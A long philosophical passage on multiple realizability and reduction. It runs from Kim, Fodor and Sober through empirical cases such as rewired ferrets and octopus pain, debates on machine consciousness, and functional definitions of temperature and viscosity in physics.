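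People's brains also differ, and a single brain changes with age and injury, so a species may be too broad a group for reduction. Kim answers that neuroscientists search for the neural basis of mental states in people generally, and presumably have good reason to think that people are similar enough. If they weren't, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology, though such a reduction would be of little use. Kim accepts that a human psychology is possible only because people are, fortunately, alike enough.

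Kim thinks that anyone who accepts multiple realization must decide whether disjunctive kinds are legitimate. If they are, pain is one of them and is a physical kind after all. If they are not, we have a concept of pain but no single property that it refers to. People would still be in pain in this second case, just as there are still tables although no science has laws about tables as such. There would be human pain and reptile pain, and a separate science of each. Psychology, as Kim puts it, "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science". Ruth Millikan reaches a similar conclusion in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), arguing that if functional properties have multiple realizers, the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots are necessarily different sciences. Kim went further in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences* (2012), arguing that no special science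 has laws and that this doesn't count against any of them as sciences.

The same reasoning would split economics into a science of wampum and a science of cheques, which is hard to believe. One reason is that the money in Fodor's example varies, but the hoarders are all human beings who would rather keep the more valuable thing, and this similarity may be enough to explain why the law holds for such different currencies. If so, money is a weaker parallel to pain than Fodor needs, because octopuses and humans differ in the mechanism that is supposed to produce the regularity.

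Evolutionary biology offers a better case against Kim. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, points out that biologists have many well-confirmed models that use fitness, including models of how altruism evolves. What makes one bacterium fitter than another has little in common physically with what makes one peacock fitter than another. Yet the models apply to both, so a kind can support useful generalizations even when its realizers are very different.

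### Fodor's reply and the puzzle he could not solve

Fodor replied to Kim in a second paper, "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years" (1997). He treats the existence of laws about pain as a matter of fact that no argument about realizers can settle in advance. He writes that "only God gets to decide" whether there are such laws and whether the pains they cover have many realizers. His evidence that such laws are possible is the success of the special sciences. For example, mountains consist of all sorts of stuff, and nobody thinks this prevents geologists from generalizing about them (quoted in Abbott, *Abstractions and implementations*).

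Fodor also proposed, as Sober reports, that a list of unlike kinds can figure in a bridge law only if it also figures in laws at its own level. This test lets him treat pain and the list of its realizers differently even though they always occur together. Pain figures in the laws of psychology, but the list "human C-fibre firing or whatever octopuses have instead" figures in no law of neurology. Kim would want to know why two things that go together as a matter of law should differ in this way, and the test doesn't explain it.

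Fodor admitted it was mysterious that countless particles, interacting in very different ways, "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties". He didn't know why there was anything except physics, and wrote, "I don't even know how to think about why."

In the schema, physics contains a law taking P1 to Q1, another taking P2 to Q2, and so on, and each law explains its own case. But the Ps are physically unlike one another, and so are the Qs. Why do all these separate laws lead from a realizer of S1 to a realizer of S2? If nothing explains this, the special-science law holds only by coincidence, and we would have no reason to expect it to hold for the next realizer.

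Part of the answer may be the definition of a parity machine, since we wouldn't call the relay box or the water box one if it didn't alternate between ODD and EVEN. But the definition doesn't explain why so many unlike things satisfy it, or why they should agree on anything further. If relay boxes and water boxes also tended to break down after the same number of presses, their shared table would not explain it.

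Loewer traces the difficulty to a conflict among Fodor's beliefs. Fodor believed that everything in the special sciences has physical constituents, and that the laws of physics completely fix how those constituents behave, or at least the chances of each behavior. It is then hard to see how a law of economics could owe its status as a law to anything but physics. Yet Fodor also held that the special sciences have laws that don't reduce to those of physics.

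Loewer distinguishes two readings of this claim. The stronger reading, which he attributes to Fodor, is that the laws of the special sciences are a further feature of the world that the laws of physics don't determine. Loewer finds this immensely implausible, because the particles that make up an economy would have to obey Gresham's law without any physical law making them do so. The weaker reading is that physics fixes all the laws, but some of the resulting patterns are easier to notice and study in another vocabulary. For example, a biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance with no idea how physics produces them. The weaker reading doesn't solve the puzzle, but it implies that the solution lies in physics. For fluids and magnets, physicists can explain why many microscopic differences don't matter at large scales.

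### Sober: too much detail is still an explanation

Sober questions whether any of this shows that physics can't explain what the special sciences explain. He begins with Putnam's 1975 example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg fifteen sixteenths of an inch on each side fits only through the square hole. Putnam thought that the dimensions explain this and that a description of every particle in the peg and board would explain it terribly or not at all. Sober replies that an explanation with more detail than we want is still an explanation. It would be a mistake to say that the peg went through because it was green, since its colour has no effect on what happens, but the particles do have an effect.

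He makes the same point about smoking and lung cancer. Suppose every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, and half of smokers inhale each. If the first carries a 30% risk of cancer and the second a 10% risk, the risk for smokers in general is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. (These numbers are only illustrative.) No smoker in this example runs a 20% risk, and a doctor who knows which carcinogen a patient inhaled can explain the cancer better than one who knows only that the patient smoked. The two carcinogens might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. The smoking explanation covers more people, while the chemical one is deeper, and Sober thinks the choice between them is a matter of taste.

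Sober also questions the claim that laws can't contain an "or". The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, and we could write it as a list joined by "or". A defender of Fodor can reply that water boils by the same process at each temperature, while the realizers of pain work in different ways. Sober accepts this difference but doesn't see why it matters. He thinks that deriving S1 → S2 from the separate physical laws and the two lists of realizers makes the law less mysterious, even though the lists contain "or". Someone who shares Fodor's puzzlement will feel that the derivation doesn't explain why the separate cases agree. Sober's view implies that this person wants a more unified explanation, and that a disunified one still explains the law.

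In his second paper, Fodor also argues, as Sober reports in a footnote, that when two claims fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the stronger one. "The As realize pain, and pain leads to avoidance" is stronger than "the As lead to avoidance", so we should accept it, including the part about pain. Sober replies that the two claims aren't rivals, since someone who accepts the second can still ask whether the first is also true. Even if we should accept the first, physics might still explain why pain leads to avoidance.

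Sober concludes that token physicalists are committed to a reductionism of their own. If the complete physical state of a system fixes its higher-level properties, then someone who knew the physical state would learn nothing more about the system's future from being told the higher-level properties:

Pr(later state | physical state now and higher-level state now) = Pr(later state | physical state now)

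The reverse doesn't generally hold. Someone who knows that a patient smokes can still learn more by finding out which carcinogen the patient inhaled. Physics is therefore complete in a way that psychology and economics are not, as Fodor's own premises imply.

### How much of the case against reduction survives

Fodor's argument still works against reduction by bridge laws that match kinds one to one, provided the realizers really are unlike. But this may rule out fewer forms of reduction than he thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that Nagel's account of reduction needs only one-way bridge laws, which state that a certain physical condition is sufficient for pain, not that it is necessary. Such laws are compatible with any number of realizers. However, a one-way law for each known realizer shows only that the special-science law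 holds in those cases. To derive it for every case, we would also need to know that the list of realizers is complete.

Sober's criticism does not apply to another argument, which concerns description instead of explanation. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a pedestrian who sees a car accident, hurries to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that 911 is the emergency number can predict the next digit. People learn the number in many ways, and dialing it may involve different neural events and muscle movements each time, so a purely physiological account would connect one way of learning it with one sequence of movements and miss what all the callers have in common. Sober allows that physics may be unable to describe such patterns meaningfully. He compares listing all the realizers to saying that pineapples and prime numbers have something in common because each is a pineapple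 or a prime number. But he notes that Putnam and Fodor set out to prove a different claim, since physics might still explain each event that falls under the pattern.

In practice the special sciences' methods are also independent of physics, whichever side is right about reduction. As *Autonomy generalised* notes, physicists badly want a theory of quantum gravity, but no psychologist expects it to help with research on implicit bias.

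For psychology, the argument also depends on a premise that Fodor did not claim to have established, that brains achieve the same psychological end by many different means. In 1974 he called this "entirely possible" and wrote that there were no firm data for any but the crudest matches between types of psychological state and types of neural state. He added that whole university departments were betting the other way.

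## Eyes, rewired brains and machines: are minds multiply realized in fact?

Fodor had already argued for that premise with Ned Block. In little more than a page, *What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) gave three kinds of evidence that types of mental state don't match types of physical state. First, brains are plastic, so a right-handed person who suffers an early brain injury may develop language in the right hemisphere. Second, in convergent evolution, distantly related species often reach similar solutions to the same problem, so they might feel pain through quite different physiology. Third, if a machine could have a psychology at all, engineers could probably build one that shared an animal's mental state without sharing the corresponding bodily state.

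Block and Fodor admitted that one-to-one matches might still turn up. They thought the decisive arguments would be empirical, but few philosophers looked closely at the evidence until the late 1990s.

### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that philosophers had been too generous about what counts as multiple realization. A red corkscrew and a blue one differ physically, but nobody would call them two ways of realizing a corkscrew. The same goes for steel and aluminium corkscrews, because both metals are rigid enough to do the job in the same way. A waiter's corkscrew, which has a single hinged lever, and a corkscrew with two levers are a better example, because they pull the cork out by different mechanisms.

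Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned this idea into four conditions, which they summarize in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

1. One science or model puts them in the same kind.
2. Another science or model puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
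4. The relevant difference is more than the ordinary variation among members of the same kind.

Colour fails the third condition because it plays no part in removing the cork. The levers pass it because they distinguish the two designs and also remove the cork, which is what makes both of them corkscrews. The fourth condition excludes cases like two watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length. The relay box and the water box that count button presses meet all four conditions, since the relay box counts with its contacts and the water box with its seesaw.

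Polger and Shapiro also set a strict standard for sameness. They deny that an hourglass realizes a watch, because it isn't watch-like enough. They also deny that two creatures must share a psychological state if they behave alike, since different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

Shapiro's 2000 paper went further and posed a dilemma, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two devices do their job in the same way, there is only one realizer. If they do it in very different ways, hardly any laws will cover both, and those few will be "numbingly dull", like the law that mousetraps can catch mice. This is close to Kim's argument about jade and has the same weakness. Biologists' models of fitness cover both bacteria and peacocks without being dull.

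### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The best-known test of plasticity comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. In a normal ferret, signals from the eyes pass through a relay in the thalamus to the visual cortex, and signals from the ears pass through a neighbouring relay to the auditory cortex. The researchers operated on ferrets one day after birth, before the cortex had received its incoming fibres. They cut the auditory relay off from the ears and removed another structure that normally receives fibres from the eyes. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

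Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, used 17 adult ferrets, six of which had undergone this operation. They showed the animals stripes at different angles. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to stripes at a certain angle, and this angle is similar for neighbouring cells. On a map of the cortex, these angles are arranged around certain points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The researchers also injected a tracer that labels the cells connected to the injection site. These cells tend to lie in separate patches.

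| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to stripes | sharply tuned to angle | equally sharply tuned | none |
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | no map |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The rewired tissue came to resemble visual cortex in several ways, including the direction of its longest connections. But its map was less regular, and its patches of connected cells were larger than those in visual cortex, though smaller than those in normal auditory cortex. Each comparison used three to six animals.

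In a companion experiment, researchers rewired only one side of the ferrets' brains and used the intact side to train the animals to go one way for a light and the other way for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they did to lights. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) concludes that they experienced it as visual. The test shows only that they classed it with lights, which is as close as this kind of test can get to an animal's experience. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped detecting the light but could still detect sounds.

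In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro deny that the rewired ferrets are a case of vision with two realizers. They point out that these ferrets do worse than normal ones on visual tasks, so the two groups don't have quite the same capacity. They add that the rewired animals see well to the extent that their auditory cortex has reorganized to resemble visual cortex. On this reading, the two groups have the same realizer where they have the same function.

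The measurements only partly fit this reading. Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as sharply tuned as those in visual cortex, although the map had a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre. So two physical arrangements do perform the same function. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that tuning and the map's layout are independent. If so, the layout, like the colour of a corkscrew, plays no part in how the job gets done, and the case fails the third condition after all. The two cortices also receive their signals mostly from different types of retinal cell, which could be a more relevant difference.

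In a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Janet Levin (2016) raises a further difficulty with the reply by asking why a similar arrangement of cells should be enough to make two pieces of tissue the same neural kind. If what matters is how the cells work together, the resemblance may be functional, and then it's unclear whether the ferret evidence supports the identity theory or functionalism.

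The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer, in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), question whether the auditory cortex acquired a new function at all. They accept that the rewired tissue caused the visual behaviour, but note that detecting a light doesn't require sensitivity to angles, which was supposedly the tissue's new ability. They think auditory cortex could already detect signals of any kind, and the surgery gave it a new kind of signal to detect. However, the laboratory that rewired the ferrets also found that they could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less well than normal animals, so the tissue did more than register that a light was on.

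Makin and Krakauer extend this view to injured brains. In mice, each whisker has its own small patch of cortex. When researchers destroyed one patch with a stroke, the neighbouring cells didn't switch to that patch's whisker, but some of them had responded to it all along. These cells became more responsive when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. Such recovery is poor evidence for multiple realization, because tissue that already did part of the job is doing more of it.

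Kenneth Aizawa thinks the ferrets are the wrong case to study. In a discussion of Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, he points out that evolution never prepared ferrets for this surgery, so we shouldn't expect their brains to compensate perfectly. He proposes studying the reflex that moves our eyes to keep the image steady when we turn our heads. Heads grow between infancy and adulthood, so the mechanism has to change for the reflex to keep working, and selection for this has been strong. Polger and Shapiro reply that nobody ever thought such adjustments prevented reduction, which is what multiple realization was supposed to do. That is a fair point against Fodor, but it makes the test depend on the conclusion that the evidence was meant to support. Mazviita Chirimuuta has a related complaint. Living things typically keep a function steady while their parts change,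 and she suspects that criteria modelled on corkscrews would exclude many such cases.

### The octopus's eye and the octopus's pain

Alex Rosenberg's *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001), a reply to Shapiro, gives a general reason to expect convergence. It traces multiple realization to natural selection, which favours whatever has a useful effect, however it is built. But Shapiro argued in a 2004 book that strong constraints limit what could realize a mind. Selection can favour only the mechanisms that physics and an animal's ancestry make available, and few of these may be able to do something as complicated as perceiving or remembering.

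Human and octopus eyes evolved separately, and both use a lens to focus an image on a retina, as a camera does. They differ in at least three ways:

- **Focusing.** Humans change the shape of the lens, while octopuses move it back and forth.
- **Wiring.** Human photoreceptors lie behind the nerve cells that carry their signals away, and the fibres leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopus photoreceptors face the light and their fibres leave from the back, so there is no blind spot.
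- **Photoreceptors.** Light reduces the electrical activity of human rods and cones but excites the octopus's receptors, which have a different structure.

By the criteria above, these eyes seem to support Putnam's view more than his opponents', though he treated them as evidence for his opponents. Both eyes focus an image and turn it into nerve signals, and the differences in their lenses and receptors are differences in how they do this, like the differences between the corkscrews' levers.

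Mark Couch disagreed in 2004, arguing that human and octopus eyes do similar but not identical things, because they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. The argument from multiple realization needs their functions to be identical. Most octopuses, for example, have only one visual pigment and probably can't see colour as we do, but they can detect the polarization of light. Couch's standard seems too strict, however. Colour-blind people's eyes respond to different stimuli from other people's, and nobody concludes that they are a different kind of organ. Whether the octopus's eye counts as a case of multiple realization depends on how much detail we include in its function.

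According to Godman's *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro do accept one case of this sort, counting the compound eyes of insects and the camera eyes of mammals as genuine multiple realizers. So natural systems can pass their test. But an eye is an organ, and the argument against the identity theory needs a mental state that passes.

Putnam had no physiological evidence that octopuses feel pain. Robyn Crook's *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021) provided some. Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each animal. The octopuses later avoided the chamber where they were kept after the injection, even if they had preferred it before, while octopuses injected with salt water did not. The animals injected with acid also tore at the skin around the injection with their beaks. They came to prefer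 a chamber where they had received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, but uninjured animals did not. Recordings from the nerves between the arms and the brain showed prolonged activity, which lidocaine stopped.

Learning to avoid a place is more than a reflex, and seeking out an anaesthetic suggests that the animal's condition bothers it. This supports Putnam's claim that octopuses feel pain, but it gives much less support to the claim that pain has a different realizer in them. Octopus brains do look very different from ours, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. But lidocaine works by blocking the sodium channels that nerve cells use to fire, and it evidently does so in octopuses as well as in mammals. Whether octopuses and mammals feel pain by the same means depends on whether one compares brain regions or sodium channels.

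### Coarse minds and fine brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale centred a 1999 paper on this point about grain. They argued that philosophers sort mental states coarsely and brain states finely. A human and an octopus both count as hungry because they both look for food, while any difference in their neurons counts as a difference in brain state. The mismatch would disappear if we described mental and brain states at the same level of detail, because a fine description of hunger would separate the octopus from the human, and a coarse description of brains would group them together.

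Bechtel and Mundale also appealed to what neuroscientists do. Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of many species when he divided the cortex into areas in the early twentieth century, and most of what scientists know about human vision began with work on monkeys and cats. Researchers identify the same area in different species partly by what it does, then use their maps to work out how vision divides into smaller tasks. They argued that this method would not work unless different species processed visual information by common mechanisms.

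Aizawa replied in 2009 that they had misdescribed the research, because claims about psychological function don't play the part in brain mapping that their argument needs. He also denied that multiple realization would prevent researchers from comparing brains across species. Two engines with different designs can still be worth comparing. Carrie Figdor pointed out in 2010 that neuroscientists recognize something close to multiple realization, which they call degeneracy, where different structures perform the same function. They use it to explain why brain scans taken during the same task show activity in different areas in different people, or in one person on different occasions.

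Shapiro shares their doubts about multiple realization but finds a flaw in their evidence. The areas they compared are homologous, meaning the species inherited them from a common ancestor, and nobody doubts that monkeys and humans have similar visual areas for that reason. A better test would compare brains that differ but support similar abilities, such as those of mammals and octopuses.

John Bickle looks for common realizers of memory at a much smaller scale than the hippocampus or the bee's mushroom bodies. In fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, turning a short-term memory into a long-term one depends on the same chain of signalling molecules inside neurons. By altering a single protein in this chain, researchers have bred animals with normal short-term memory that can't form long-term memories. Bickle expects to find more such cases, because evolution rarely changes the molecules that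 cells depend on most. Aizawa replies that the proteins in the chain, and the genes that code for them, also vary between species. By Shapiro's standard, that variation matters only if it changes how the proteins perform their function.

Polger and Shapiro treat memory as an umbrella term for several related capacities, each found in only some animals. This resembles Kim's proposal to split pain into human pain and reptile pain, but psychologists already distinguish several kinds of memory for their own reasons. Ronald Endicott complained in 2017 that Polger and Shapiro's book, which defends a modest identity theory, offers few if any examples of a mental state identical to a brain state. So far, critics of multiple realization have been better at rejecting supposed cases of it than at supplying identities to replace them.

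### Machines and silicon

Polger and Shapiro reply that Block and Fodor's argument from machines begs the question, because a machine with a psychology like ours might need processing units that resemble our brains in the relevant respects, whatever their material. Levin objects that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly like neurons, the standard of likeness is so loose that the case seems to be multiple realization after all.

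Many philosophers find the argument convincing because they think of the mind as a computer program, and the same program can run on many kinds of hardware. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, question the comparison. Scientists can model a process computationally even if it isn't a computation. One could describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but nobody thinks a stomach is a computer. When neuroscientists say that the brain computes, they often mean only that something inside it explains cognition. A defender such as Gualtiero Piccinini can answer that brains literally compute, and he defines computing so that different materials can do it. The conclusion then depends on whether brains compute in his sense.

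The recent dispute is mostly about consciousness. In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao argues that Putnam's bet looks less plausible the more we learn about neurons, because what a thing does limits what it can be made of. Neurons do much more than pass on electrical pulses. For instance, they respond to many chemicals and keep altering their own connections. Anything that did all of this might have to be very similar to a neuron.

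Cao's argument threatens a thought experiment that functionalists have relied on for decades, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that the person's experience would not fade, because otherwise the person would keep making the same judgments about it and so become badly mistaken about their own mind while still thinking normally. If Cao is right, nobody could make the chips. A functionalist can answer that the chips need to copy only the activity that matters to the mind, but the two sides disagree about which activity that is.

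Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because brains regulate bodies that must keep themselves going, and because one can't cleanly separate a brain's program from its hardware. So he thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious along its current path. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, instead adopt the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness. They assessed AI systems using indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one that had the indicators.

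Block, who helped to start the argument in 1972, now doubts that either side has settled it. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes the computational roles in a mind from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. An advanced AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the roles matter, but a worse one if the mechanisms matter, in which case AI may never be conscious. Humans are the one undisputed case of consciousness, and they have both the roles and the mechanisms, so evidence from humans alone can't easily separate the two.

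## Temperature and liquids: functional definitions in physics

Putnam called "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" a "perfectly good example" of a true identity between properties, one that science had established. The identity holds even though a cook can know that the stove is hot without having heard of molecules. Similarly, the fact that patients can know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains doesn't show that pain isn't a brain state. Putnam did argue that pain isn't a brain state, but he used the example of the octopus to do so.

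By the 1980s, philosophers including Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç were using temperature as an example of multiple realization (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy only in a gas. It is something slightly different in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate, and something else in a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. But temperature is a textbook example of successful reduction, so these philosophers concluded that having many realizers doesn't prevent reduction.

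The contrast between gases and solids is weaker than it looks. Condensed Concepts' *What is temperature?* (2026) notes that, as long as quantum effects are small, the atoms of a solid or a liquid have the same average kinetic energy as those of a gas at the same temperature. Systems in which nothing needs to move are better examples of multiple realization, and physicists use a more general definition of temperature for them.

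### Temperature without motion

The general definition uses entropy. Take all the microscopic arrangements that a system could be in, given its energy, volume and number of particles, and let Ω be how many there are. The entropy is S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The temperature T is then given by

1/T = dS/dE

with the volume and the number of particles held fixed. In a cold system, a little extra energy opens up many more arrangements. In a hot one, the same energy makes less difference.

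This definition matches the ordinary idea of temperature because it explains which way heat flows. Suppose one joule passes from a large body at 400 K to a large body at 300 K. The hot body loses 1/400 J/K of entropy and the cold one gains 1/300 J/K, so the total rises by about 0.0008 J/K. That increase multiplies the number of joint arrangements by e raised to the power 6 × 10¹⁹. Random exchanges of energy therefore carry heat from hot to cold almost without exception, and the flow stops when dS/dE is the same in both bodies. HyperPhysics' *What is Temperature?* acknowledges that this account is far less intuitive than fast molecules hitting slow ones, but recommends it as more reliable because systems can store energy in many ways.

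**A dilute gas.** Each of N atoms can move in three directions, so the energy E is divided among 3N components of motion. The number of ways of dividing it grows as E raised to the power 3N/2, which gives

S = (3/2)Nk ln E + terms that don't depend on E.

So dS/dE is 3Nk/2E. Setting this equal to 1/T gives an average energy per atom of 3kT/2, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K (about 27 °C). Putnam's identity is therefore a special case of the general definition.

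**Two-level spins.** Now take N atoms fixed in place, each of which acts as a tiny magnet because of its spin. In a magnetic field, each spin has a lower and an upper state, separated by an energy ε. If n spins are in the upper state, counting the ways to choose them gives

1/T = (k/ε) ln((N − n)/n).

If 20 spins out of 100 are in the upper state, kT is about 0.72ε. At 50 out of 100 the temperature is infinite, because the number of arrangements is at its maximum. With 80 in the upper state, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so dS/dE and the temperature are both negative. Such a system is hotter than anything with a positive temperature, because when it passes energy to an ordinary body, the entropy of both increases.

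In 1951, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in the nuclear spins of a lithium fluoride crystal. The crystal's atoms kept vibrating as they do at room temperature, so their kinetic energy did not reflect the negative temperature. A lecturer on the OpenCourseWare site of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University uses spins to argue against the intuition that temperature is proportional to average energy.

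**Thermal radiation.** The walls of a hot, empty oven fill it with electromagnetic radiation. The entropy of this radiation is proportional to E raised to the power 3/4, and the definition then gives

E = aVT⁴

where V is the volume and a is a constant, about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard units. At 300 K, a cubic metre contains about six millionths of a joule of radiation, while the molecules in a cubic metre of air have about 150,000 joules of kinetic energy. One might try to rescue Putnam's identity by counting the energy of photons, the particles of light, as kinetic. But the average photon has about 2.7kT, compared with 1.5kT for an atom of gas at the same temperature.

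| | Dilute gas | Two-level spins | Thermal radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the energy is | moving atoms | spins in the upper state | electromagnetic waves |
| Energy at temperature T | 3NkT/2 | Nε/(e^(ε/kT) + 1) | aVT⁴ |
| Effect of doubling T | energy doubles | energy rises, but stays below Nε/2 | energy rises sixteenfold |
| Can T be negative? | no | yes | no |

All of these systems exist. Radiation at 2.7 K, left over from the early universe, fills space, and physicists also assign temperatures to the horizons of black holes. The argument that temperature is multiply realizable therefore doesn't depend on a hypothetical case like the Martian. The three systems also seem to pass the test that Polger and Shapiro developed using corkscrews. They differ in how they take up energy, and taking up energy gives each of them a temperature.

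Systems at the same temperature share the value of dS/dE and whatever follows from it. If a gas, a set of spins and some radiation are all at 300 K, no heat will flow between them on average. Physicists could define temperature without knowing what anything was made of because, for any system, dividing a small amount of heat that enters it by a suitable function of its temperature gives the change in its entropy. According to Condensed Concepts (2026), the physicist Mark Zemansky thought it extraordinary that the same function works for every system.

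This bears on Kim's worry about jade. Someone who had studied only gases would be right to expect heat to flow from hot spins to cold ones, but wrong to expect the spins' energy to double with their temperature. Generalizations that belong to temperature's functional role extend to new realizers, while others often fail. The same seemed to be true of pain, but physicists can calculate which generalizations about temperature will extend.

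### Water, brass and molasses

Temperature has one formula for very different systems. Viscosity, the thickness of a liquid, is a harder case, and Knox and Wallace (2023), in *Functionalism Fit for Physics*, use it to ask what functional definitions in physics amount to. Water, molten brass and molasses have little in common chemically, but they all flow as the incompressible Navier-Stokes equation predicts:

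∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∇²u = −(1/ρ)∇p + g

Here u is the liquid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ρ its density, ν its viscosity and g the pull of gravity. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of liquid as it moves along. The right side includes the push from differences in pressure and the pull of gravity. The term with ν describes how the surrounding liquid drags the parcel towards the average velocity of the liquid around it. For molasses, ν is thousands of times larger than for water.

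One can read this equation as a functional definition, much like the table for the parity machine. A liquid is whatever obeys the equation, and its viscosity is whatever plays the part of ν. To find out what plays that part, one would turn to the molecules. Knox and Wallace sketch how physicists derive the equation:

1. Start with the density of the molecules, which is very high at each molecule and zero in between.
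2. Rewrite this spiky function as a sum of smooth waves of different wavelengths, a step known as a Fourier transform.
3. Look for conditions in which the relatively few long waves develop almost independently of the details of the short ones.
4. Find further approximations under which the long waves obey the Navier-Stokes equation.
5. Read off the number that appears in the place of ν.

No molecule has a viscosity, and the number in the last step depends on the molecules in complicated ways. In a gas, layers drag on each other mainly because molecules wander between them. The molecules move faster when the gas is warm, so warm air is more viscous than cold air. In a liquid, the drag comes mainly from molecules squeezing past their neighbours, which is easier when the liquid is warm, so cold molasses barely pours. The liquid itself has no obvious molecular counterpart either, because it is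 smooth and continuous and a collection of molecules is not. The derivation treats the liquid as a pattern in the long waves.

### Zombie liquids

Knox and Wallace think philosophers have used "functionalism" for two views. On one of them, causal-role functionalism, which they attribute to Fodor and Lewis, a functional description is a hypothesis that something at a lower level plays the role described. For example, my belief that there is wine in the glass is some state of my neurons that is caused by light from the glass and, together with a desire for wine, makes me take a sip. The success of everyday psychology is good evidence that such states exist. But if neuroscientists found nothing that played this role, I would turn out to have no such belief.

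According to constitutive functionalism, having the property just means behaving as the theory describes. Daniel Dennett, for example, held that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can successfully predict its actions by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. On this view, no discovery about neurons could show that such a system lacks beliefs. Neuroscientists can still investigate how it manages to behave that way, but that is a separate question.

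The two views disagree about a machine that behaves exactly like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. A causal-role functionalist can say that the machine has no beliefs, because nothing in the table plays the role of a belief. Philosophers call such an imaginary being a zombie, though this one lacks beliefs rather than feelings. A constitutive functionalist holds that this kind of zombie is impossible.

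Knox and Wallace then apply the distinction to water. If a liquid has a viscosity only when something molecular plays the role of ν, and nothing does, then water has no viscosity and is a zombie liquid that merely behaves as if it had one. Some people accept a conclusion of this kind because they think a liquid must be continuous at every scale, and nothing in nature is. But the same reasoning would apply to molecules, because particles have no simple counterpart in quantum field theory, which is more fundamental, and physicists expect to find a theory more fundamental still. Almost everything we encounter would then be a zombie. This is awkward for causal-role functionalists, who usually want to say that the things our theories describe are real.

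Constitutive functionalists avoid the problem. They hold that for water to have a certain viscosity is for it to flow as the equation describes when ν has that value. An astronomer could therefore know the viscosity of a liquid deep inside a distant planet without knowing its chemistry. The view also handles borderline cases such as oobleck, a mixture of starch and water that drips from a spoon but resists like a solid when the spoon hits it. On this view, oobleck is a liquid in one situation and a solid in the other, which matches how people talk about it.

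If this is right, the success of the Navier-Stokes equation supports no particular account of what liquids are made of. The behavior of fluids and magnets near their critical points is even more strikingly independent of microscopic detail. *The emergence of spacetime* (2024) applies the distinction to quantum gravity, where the role is that of spacetime.

Knox and Wallace also consider an example that doesn't involve molecules. To derive Newton's theory of gravity from general relativity, physicists assume that gravity is weak and that matter moves slowly. One component of the metric then obeys Newton's equation for the gravitational potential, which seems to give a bridge law identifying the two. But two black holes that are far apart also orbit each other roughly as Newton's theory predicts, although gravity is very strong close to each of them. In that case, the potential corresponds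 to a component of a smoothed-out metric. Knox and Wallace remark that this is multiple realization in a sense, although the underlying theory is the same in both cases.

### Butterfield and Gomes: functionalism as reduction

Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, defend a view that Knox and Wallace classify as causal-role functionalism. Butterfield and Gomes follow Lewis and regard functionalism as an improvement on Nagel's account of reduction. On their account, one deduces a bridge law, as in Lewis's argument about pain, whereas many philosophers have thought of it as an optional extra hypothesis.

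Lewis's method also solves a problem of circularity. The belief that it is raining makes people take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and the desire to stay dry does so only if they believe it is raining, so defining either state requires mentioning the other. A rich enough theory can specify both at once, just as the detective's story specifies X, Y and Z together.

Butterfield and Gomes headed their discussion of multiple realizability "no worries". They side with Sober in accepting disjunctive definitions, and think anyone who dislikes such definitions can settle for local reductions like Kim's. Temperature supports their view, since physicists can derive the behaviour of gases, spins and radiation despite the differences between these systems.

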